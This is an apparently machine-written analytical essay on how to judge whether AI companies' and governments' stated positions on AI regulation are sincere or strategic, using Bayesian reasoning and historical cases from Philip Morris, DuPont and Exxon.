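# Judging the motives behind AI companies' and governments' positions on AI regulation

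## The dispute over motives and the terms needed to follow it

Since at least 2023, companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned that the technology could do great harm, and several have asked governments to regulate it. Most industries resist regulation, so these requests have started a long argument about the companies' motives. Some people take the companies at their word. Others think the warnings are advertising, or a way of getting laws that smaller competitors cannot afford to obey. People have similar suspicions about opponents of regulation and about the governments that have to decide.

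The argument centres on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. On 30 November 2026, leaders of all three called for limits on AI within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), a column for the news site Axios. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sketched a law that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside the labs, and limit how fast a lab may use one AI model to build the next. He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model.

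The other two labs asked for something looser. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

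David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, answered that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators cost roughly the same however large the company, so a big lab with a single family of models can afford them but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

### Who makes the accusation

Sacks has been saying this for more than a year. In October 2025, when he was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. He left the czar post in March 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*)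 and moved to the advisory council.

By August, Sacks had a fuller version of the argument, which Kahn (2026) set out in Fortune in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He argued that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, so startups and makers of open-source models drop out. (The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers and is known for long queues.) Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of modern AI, has argued along similar lines, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a June 2026 AFP report in The Star.

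The same report also includes critics from the other direction. The campaign group Stop AI dismissed the labs' commitments as empty words. Gary Marcus, an academic known for attacking exaggerated claims about AI, said that the labs' talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe a hostile public before the companies sold shares on the stock market. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objected that the real danger lies in the present, in lost jobs, wider surveillance and the concentration of power. Her objection is about which dangers deserve attention, not about anyone's motives. But people who raise it often also suspect that companies talk about distant catastrophe to draw attention away from harm they are doing now.

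In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that this suspicion and two others are false. One of the others is that warnings about AI are hype, because a system clever enough to threaten humanity must also be clever enough to run a customer's office. The other is regulatory capture, which Alexander considers the most popular of the three.

These stories do not fit together well. A company that wants a law to shut out its competitors needs the law to pass in a form that hurts smaller firms. A company that only wants to calm the public before a share sale benefits from the announcement itself, and may prefer that no law follow. So if a lab had lobbied hard for a strict bill, that would support Sacks's account and count against Marcus's. Because the opposing camps disagree about what the labs' ulterior motives are, their agreement that such motives exist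 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of the critics want AI regulation but don't want the companies to write it. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The people who resist regulation have interests too. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and when he was appointed, Fortune (2024) reported that he had helped Trump raise money from technology donors, partly by hosting an event at his home. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, noted that almost all of the first 13 members named to the council that Sacks now co-chairs were current or former chief executives of big technology companies. Facts like these support the same inference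 about Sacks that he draws about Anthropic, and about as well. They show that he has an interest but not what he believes. He may simply think the danger is small. In September 2026 he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Governments' motives are also disputed. In *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025) attributed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic to the company's principles. Anthropic's defenders have interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" when Sacks attacked it, is a partner in an investment firm that owns part of it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ignoring everyone with a stake in the outcome would leave very few people to listen to.

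### Sincere positions, strategic positions and cheap talk

A position is sincere if someone holds it because they believe the reasons they give for it. It is strategic if they take it to gain some advantage that isn't among those reasons. If Amodei asks for compulsory audits because he thinks unaudited models are dangerous, his position is sincere. If he tells Congress the models are dangerous but asks for audits because they would burden a competitor, his position is strategic.

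Quite often, belief and advantage both support a position, and neither alone explains it. These are called mixed motives. An outside observer has trouble telling which motive is stronger, because a person with mixed motives acts the same way in either case. That person may find it just as hard to tell.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, whether it is true or false. An insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one, so it gives the listener little evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's November statement has been criticized as cheap talk. One of its two principles calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the other would have labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, argued in *People must remain in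 control of the future* (2026) that "evolving limits" is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His reading is understandable, because a limit that can move binds nobody until someone settles who may move it and on what grounds. Even so, cheap talk can be sincere, and Altman and Brockman may mean what the statement says.

### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The term describes what happens to regulation, and Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei first called for slower development, so for now Sacks can only be alleging an attempt. Capture also does not require insincerity, since a company can capture a regulator even if its leaders honestly believe that the rules they favour are good for everyone.

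The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his account, they usually want control over the entry of rivals more than cash from the state, which newcomers would come to share. They tend to get their way because a compact industry with a lot at stake can organise to lobby and finance campaigns, as ProMarket (2021) explains, while consumers are scattered and poorly informed.

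Stigler's clearest example resembles what Sacks alleges. In the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler thought the railways had indisputably influenced these limits.

Stigler's paper gives less support than people who cite it may expect to the story that large firms use regulation to crush small ones. Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. As evidence, he cited the government's oil import quotas, which equalled 11.4 per cent of the oil processed by the smallest refineries but only 3.8 per cent for the largest. He also granted that some regulation burdens the industry it covers, though he considered this exceptional. An essay on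 ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" first among the paper's weaknesses, as an overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes two interested parties, where Stigler's theory has one. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive ones, but some of their representatives were afraid that he would succeed. He explained this by comparing the regulations to laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because closed shops sent them customers. The Baptists brought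 a moral case for the ban, which the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win, as Dwight Lee observes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*.

The comparison fits AI fairly well. Researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and a lab that hopes a safety law will drive out some of its competitors would be the bootlegger. But we can't tell from the bootleggers' support whether Sunday closing was good for the town, and their support doesn't make the Baptists any less sincere. The comparison also fits less well for someone like Amodei, who is suspected of having both motives, because Yandle's two motives belong to different groups.

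### Sincerity, gain and truth

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker gains, and whether the claim is true. Suppose the head of a large restaurant chain tells a city council that dirty kitchens make people ill, and asks for compulsory inspections. One might look at what she has said in private, or said before she owned any restaurants, to find out whether she believes it. One would compare the cost of an inspection per meal at her chain with the cost at a single café to find out whether she gains. Hospital records, which would be the same if she had never spoken, would help to show whether dirty kitchens make people ill.

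A rule can favour big firms and still be worth having. Kahn argues that restaurant chains probably do find food safety laws easier to follow, but that the public is still better off with those laws. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has made a similar point about medicines. American law requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small inventors can. The requirement therefore benefits large firms, whether or not the tests protect patients.

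Gain is also poor evidence of insincerity because belief can come first and produce the interest. A company whose founders believe in audits will probably audit itself. If the law later requires audits of everybody, the founders' belief will have given the company an advantage, because it has already paid for audits and its competitors have not. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing that Anthropic already does. That may well be accurate, but we would expect it whether Amodei was sincere or scheming.

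Karpf treats Amodei's sincerity, his commercial interests, the problem he describes and the remedy he proposes as separate questions. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He agrees entirely that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but he rejects the remedy because he expects outside evaluators to be useless unless the government stands behind them.

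People can be sincere and still be wrong. LeCun and Amodei may both be honest, but they cannot both be right about how dangerous AI is. Someone with bad motives can also say something true because it is useful to them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for calling for regulation. The first two are partly complaints that its warnings about AI are exaggerated, which one can check against the evidence. Capture is a complaint about who benefits, and Amodei's usual reply is also about who benefits. Kahn quotes him saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. If that is right, it answers Sacks on who gains from regulation, but it would not show that the warnings are true.

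A speaker's motives help in judging whether a claim is true when the speaker's word is most of the evidence. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Few people outside those companies can test an unreleased model, so a reader has to ask who is making the claim and what they stand to gain. Those motives matter much less when anyone can examine the model.

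## Stating an accusation of cynicism so that evidence can test it

Critics can say that a lab is protecting its profits if it opposes a safety bill, and that it wants to burden its competitors if it supports the bill. Either charge may be true, but nobody can test an accusation that fits everything a company might do. To make the accusation testable, the accuser has to say which advantage the company is after.

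### Five versions of the accusation

The simplest accusation is that AI companies' warnings are advertising. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called the statement "something like a reverse marketing campaign", because most technology products promise only to change our lives, not to put them at risk. The critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such warnings are also aimed at investors.

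Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the more careful claim that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and that the same warning can be both alarm and advertisement. This could be true even if every executive were honest. So evidence that warnings attract investors supports Serazio's claim, but it is little help in judging why the executives gave the warnings.

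System cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training and failures, are a better test because companies publish them voluntarily and choose what to include. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a much-repeated story but left out the prompts and interventions people had supplied. Leaving out the human help makes a model look more capable, while someone who only wanted to measure the danger would have had a reason to include it.

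Anyone who claims that companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise their products also has to explain why so many companies pass up the publicity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have also played down the danger, although all three had AI or AI chips to sell.

To support his accusation that Anthropic wants rules only Anthropic can easily obey, Sacks would have to point to a law that burdens small firms more than large ones, not just to warnings.

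A third accusation is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is doing now. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lists environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers among the things the companies don't want people to look at.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making. He recounts that in December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic, pointing to enormous future harm instead of disputing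 the evidence of present harm. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of extinction, he says, made those problems look small and let the companies argue that only they could control what they had built. He doubts that anyone planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

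Kayser-Bril treats AI companies' new strategy of warning that their own products might kill everyone as a sign of duplicity, but its novelty could also be evidence of sincerity. If denying harm has served other industries so well, a purely self-interested company could have done the same and had no obvious reason to issue such a warning. Kayser-Bril himself notes that Meta and YouTube still used that method in court in March 2026, when their experts argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. His stronger evidence is that executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023 and none of them then stopped. But a company may sincerely want everyone to pause and see no point in pausing alone.

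Two groups of researchers have examined whether the distraction happens at all. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the argument into premises and found most of them poorly supported. They saw no evidence, for example, that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI, because the success of ChatGPT would explain both the money and the worry. They also noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. And they thought distraction would be a risky plan for a company, because frightened lawmakers may regulate more, and sooner. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a moratorium, so these researchers aren't all neutral either.)

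Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint of distraction that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

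That is fairly good evidence about newspaper readers, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. It is also evidence of an effect, not of what a company intended, since a company could try to distract people and fail.

The fourth accusation is that companies offer to regulate themselves to delay binding law. Kayser-Bril notes that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023 and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that the companies had designed in the United States. An essay in Scientific American called those commitments "toothless". A newer example is the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed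 up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define their own oversight. Signing it is weak evidence about any one company's motives, because a company that wanted strict laws would probably also have signed a voluntary pact if the president offered one.

The last accusation concerns recruitment and reputation. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* suggests that nothing appeals more to future employees and investors than a machine that might become superintelligent. It is harsher about campaigners outside the companies, arguing that panic is their product. These outsiders may not be neutral witnesses, because someone with no AI to sell may still have a career that depends on warning about it.

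### Sincerity, mixed motives and self-deception

None of the five accusations means much until one compares it with the possibility that the speaker is sincere, has mixed motives, or is self-deceived, honestly believing something because it suits them to believe it. The science writer Philip Ball says in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the technology companies promoted a myth of brilliant men with uniquely powerful inventions so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

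Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is equally sure that insiders who warn of extinction mean it. But he thinks each lab's leader has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company getting there first. If so, the leader's private emails would show the same conviction as his speeches, but he might abandon the belief if the company's interests changed.

| Explanation | What it predicts that its rivals do not | What would count against it |
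|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings dwell on the power of the company's own models and cluster around launches and share sales | Warnings that drive customers away and continue anyway |
| Shutting out rivals | The company lobbies for a specific law that weighs most on smaller firms, and resists exempting them | It asks for the exemption itself |
| Distraction | Warnings grow louder when a lawsuit or bill about present harm comes close | It backs rules on present harms too |
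| Delay | The company praises regulation in general and opposes each binding bill | It works to pass a binding bill that has a real chance |
| Recruitment and reputation | The company says what researchers want to hear, and changes its message when they change their minds | It holds to a position that costs it staff |
| Sincere concern | The company supports rules that hurt it, even when nobody is watching | Its leaders dismiss the danger in private |
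| Mixed motives | Support for rules is real but fades as the cost to the company rises | Support stays the same whatever the cost |
| Self-deception | Private and public statements agree, but what "safety requires" changes with the company's interests | The belief stays put after the interest has reversed |

Several of these accusations can be true together. A warning might impress both investors and recruits, for example. But seeking delay conflicts with shutting out rivals, because a company that wants delay should not back a specific binding bill, and a company that wants to burden its rivals has to. Sacks blames Anthropic for a wave of state regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks the industry's warnings helped to keep regulation away. Each could be right about a different company or year, but they can hardly both be right about the main reason for what one company did about one bill.

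A company can get around this test by supporting a bill that it expects to fail, or by supporting a weak federal law in the hope that it will pre-empt (override) stricter state laws. Support is therefore most informative when the bill could pass and would leave the company under tighter rules than before.

### How far a piece of evidence should move us

Bayes' rule tells us how much to change our minds. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. For two explanations, A and B, and a piece of evidence, E:

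P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

P means "the probability of". The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if A is true divided by how probable it is if B is true. If the ratio is close to 1, even evidence that looks dramatic hardly changes the odds.

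Suppose a lab publicly backs a binding bill that has a fair chance of passing and would fine the lab for breaches. The numbers that follow are illustrative. An observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the lab's position is mainly sincere, a 40 per cent chance that it is mainly strategic and a 40 per cent chance that its motives are mixed, which can include self-deception. A sincere lab would have a 60 per cent chance of backing such a bill, and a lab with mixed motives would have a 40 per cent chance.

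The probability that a strategic lab would back the bill takes more thought to estimate, because "strategic" covers accusations that predict different things. Suppose the observer thinks that, if the lab is strategic, there is a 0.25 probability that it mainly wants to shut out rivals and a 0.75 probability that it has another motive, such as advertising or delay. If the lab would back the bill with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the overall probability is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2.

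| Explanation | Before | Chance of backing the bill | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly sincere | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Mainly strategic | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Mixed | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 44% |

Each value in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of the products, 0.36. Mixed motives remain the most likely explanation, but the odds of sincere to strategic motives rise from 1:2 to 3:2, because the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

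The total for "strategic" combines two changes in opposite directions. The probability that the lab wants to shut out rivals rises from 10 per cent to 14 per cent, while the probability of all the other strategic explanations together falls from 30 per cent to 8. For someone like Sacks, who suspects only that the lab wants to shut out rivals, the ratio is just 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and he would be right to be unimpressed. He and the first observer should draw different lessons from the same bill because they began with different accusations.

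A general call for regulation does little to test an accusation of cynicism. In September 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a private forum with more than 20 technology executives and civil rights advocates. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) lists Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman among them. Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. But according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023), they did not agree on what Congress should do and were split over a proposal for a new federal agency.

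An executive gives up nothing by raising a hand, and almost every explanation predicts it. If a sincere executive or one with mixed motives would do it with probability 0.95 and a strategic one with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio of sincere to strategic is about 1.06. The observer who began with a 20 per cent probability of sincerity ends at 20.4 per cent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

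Likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent once we assume a given explanation. Suppose the lab that backed the bill also praises it in a blog post and in testimony to Congress. If we gave the endorsement, the post and the testimony a ratio of 3 each and multiplied them, we would get 27, which would turn odds of 1 to 2 into 27 to 2. But a lab that has decided to back a bill will praise it wherever it speaks, whatever its motive. Once we know about the endorsement, the ratio for the blog post is therefore close to 1.

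Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his colleague Evan Hubinger backed him up. Karpf argues that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to one intellectual movement, rationalism, whose members have talked one another into the same conclusions. Even if Karpf exaggerates, Coxon and Hubinger were colleagues at one company, so their agreement doesn't amount to two independent investigations.

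Critics' evidence can overlap too. The Tech Policy Lab page that quotes Bender takes her words from a BBC article on why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* is an extract from the same article. All three pages come from one piece of reporting, though a reader might count them as three sources.

### The genetic fallacy and its limit

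The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Griffin avoids it when he compares the 2023 statement to marketing but adds that the danger is "very real indeed". People can also make the mistake in the speaker's favour. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all. Karpf replied that their belief is no reason for us to share it, which is correct as far as it goes. He would commit the fallacy only if he concluded from the insiders' ideology that they were wrong.

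Discounting a claim because of the speaker's motive is not a fallacy when the claim rests only on the speaker's word. Suppose a lab says, without offering proof, that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. A lab with nothing to gain might say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 9. A lab that expects the claim to impress investors might say it with probability 0.9 if true and 0.6 if false, a ratio of only 1.5. The second lab may be telling the truth, but its statement is much weaker evidence.

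Outside testers with a stake in the answer would need the same discount, unless they publish enough for somebody else to repeat the test.

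## What past industries' requests for regulation turned out to mean

The example of the lab and the bill used invented starting probabilities. It would be better to base them on a record of how earlier companies' requests for regulation turned out. We have something like that record for a few companies, because lawsuits, journalists or the companies themselves later made internal documents public.

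### Philip Morris and the regulation of cigarettes

In August 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the world's largest tobacco company, and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never meant the agency to have that power. Philip Morris soon began saying that it wanted some form of regulation.

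*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) examines the company's reasons using about 3,000 internal documents that became public after a 1998 legal settlement between the industry and 46 states. In June 2000, Philip Morris explained its position by saying that an industry benefits from knowing the rules. Before saying much more, it paid for 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and the company then chose "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages in an internal memo. So a company's admission that a rule would be good for business may itself be a calculated message.

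In March 2001 Steve Parrish, who ran corporate affairs at Philip Morris, gave the board a different explanation. He said regulation was part of a larger plan to make the company look like a normal, legitimate business. A company poll that month found that hearing about its support for FDA regulation cut the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company from 50 per cent to 35. A better image could also help with jurors, and Philip Morris later cited its support for regulation in defending itself against the government's racketeering suit. Parrish's speech is good but imperfect evidence of the company's motives, because an executive who wants directors to approve a policy will describe it as good for the company even if he also thinks it is right.

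Philip Morris also thought some regulation was inevitable, and it expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. It said so both publicly and privately.

The tobacco company's terms revealed more about its motives than its stated reasons did. In a paper published in March 2001, it said that the FDA should not be able to make cigarettes taste bad or remove all the nicotine, and that companies should be free to keep calling some cigarettes "light". The paper left out one of the company's main conditions, which was to keep a clause in a 1965 law that courts had read as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. When a Senate draft proposed to repeal the clause, the company's chief lobbyist warned the senator's staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

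Philip Morris also hid some of its support. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company did not back a House bill by Representative Tom Davis, yet the company's public relations firm appears to have drafted Davis's talking points and his letter to colleagues. A Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that opposition from other tobacco companies was "actually a good thing", because it kept the effort from looking pro-tobacco.

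A careful newspaper reader in 2001 could have worked out much of this. The lawsuit against the FDA was public, as was the 1998 settlement, which cost the industry $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, another study of the company's documents. In June 2001, four health groups, including the American Cancer Society, pointed out that the Davis bill's protection for the taste of cigarettes was a large loophole. Outsiders could therefore see that Philip Morris wanted weak regulation, though they didn't know about the focus groups, the drafting for Davis or the condition about lawsuits.

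The company's earlier opposition to regulation had been an equally poor guide to its thinking, since it began discussing a change of policy in October 1998, nearly a year and a half before it won in court. Landman, writing for the campaign site PR Watch, describes a memo from that year in which a company lawyer recommended supporting regulation to preserve the principle that adults may accept the risks of smoking.

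In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a broader bill that the main health groups also supported, but the bill failed. McDaniel and Malone think the company probably knew it would fail, but this is a guess, because they had found only 115 company documents from 2003 and none from 2004. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), Malone urged caution about any bill the company liked, because 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Congress passed a tobacco law in 2009. In *The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy*, Weiss (2024) calls it a milestone in the fight against smoking-related disease, although he used to work for an e-cigarette maker and accuses the regulator of capture in his title.

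### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and DuPont had more than half of the American capacity to produce them. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile asked Congress to wait. *Du Pont*, a case study by Greenpeace, quotes the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975.

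In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs, and in March 1988 it said it would stop producing them entirely. The company said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that it was also following its economic interests.

Considerable evidence supports the scientific explanation. British researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modelling the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to stop increasing production. One of the two, Mac McFarland, then sat on an international panel that reported in March 1988 that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its CFC phase-out within a week of that report.

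But the business was doing badly. American consumers had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, which left manufacturers with too much capacity. Prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, with only a few companies able to make them. Nobody would pay that while CFCs were available, so the company needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

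Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. That may well be true. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had already concluded in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, so there was little left to discuss. They also report that the vice-president for external affairs wanted DuPont to announce first to get most of the public credit.

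It is hard to tell how much DuPont was motivated by science and how much by profit, because both mostly favored the same decisions. In the early 1980s, for instance, the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, a decision that either motive alone might explain.

Mixed motives explain DuPont's record on CFCs better than any single motive does. In 1980, after an Academy report had predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the government proposed wider restrictions and DuPont helped to organise a lobbying alliance against them. This counts against its claim to have followed the science, though not decisively, since DuPont had always said it would wait for hard evidence and nobody had yet measured a loss. In 1990 DuPont resisted a ban on some of its own substitutes, which harmed ozone, though less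 than CFCs did. The Cry Wolf Project also records DuPont's testimony that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Yet in 1991 its executives encouraged the government to speed up the phase-out.

DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont’s CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998). Their expiry therefore does not explain why the company gave up CFCs four decades later, though some observers cynically guessed that it did.

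Anyone could have checked those dates at the time, or found the weak prices in official trade statistics. European producers openly suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Outsiders could not see the scientists' 1986 assessment or the argument about credit. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered to help them. Those officials could choose what to disclose, so their accounts are weaker evidence than documents released under a court order.

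### Exxon's research and its advertisements

Exxon is a useful comparison because it argued against regulation. A company's claims about a danger need the same checking whether it plays the danger down or up.

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and their merged successor, ExxonMobil. The set comprised 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid opinion pieces that ran in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. One of them coded every document, and both independently coded a sample of 36 documents as a check. They agreed on the overall position 89 per cent of the time.

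They also allowed for doubt that was reasonable when the company expressed it. They excused doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the planet was warming, and doubts expressed up to 1995 about whether people were the cause. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, first reached those two conclusions in those years.

Among documents that took a position, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers, 80 per cent of the internal documents and 66 per cent of the other publications acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. Sixty-four per cent of the advertorials also expressed doubt that anyone could solve the problem, compared with 3 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers.

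The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance. Without it, 17 per cent acknowledge human-caused warming, 22 per cent doubt it and 61 per cent do both. All but two of these documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, so most are weak evidence of what executives believed when the advertorials ran. The peer-reviewed papers make a fairer comparison because they kept appearing during those years. Exxon's main climate scientist contributed to the 1995 IPCC report, which found a "discernible human influence on global climate". Two years later, a Mobil advertorial said, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

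Exxon and Mobil were still separate companies then, and a critic objected to treating them as one. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered with evidence from a larger collection of 1,448 advertisements.

ExxonMobil's defence was that it had published its research openly. Supran and Oreskes agree that it did not suppress the science, but object that it contributed "quietly to the science and loudly to raising doubts about it". Anyone with a good university library could therefore have noticed the contradiction at the time. The internal documents added evidence of intent, including a plan from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. AI companies also publish research, so people can compare it with the companies' public statements without waiting for internal records.

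### Wanting a law and settling for one

Philip Morris supported regulation partly because it expected some to pass anyway. Political scientists have long used the history of the American welfare state to debate how to tell this kind of support from sincere support.

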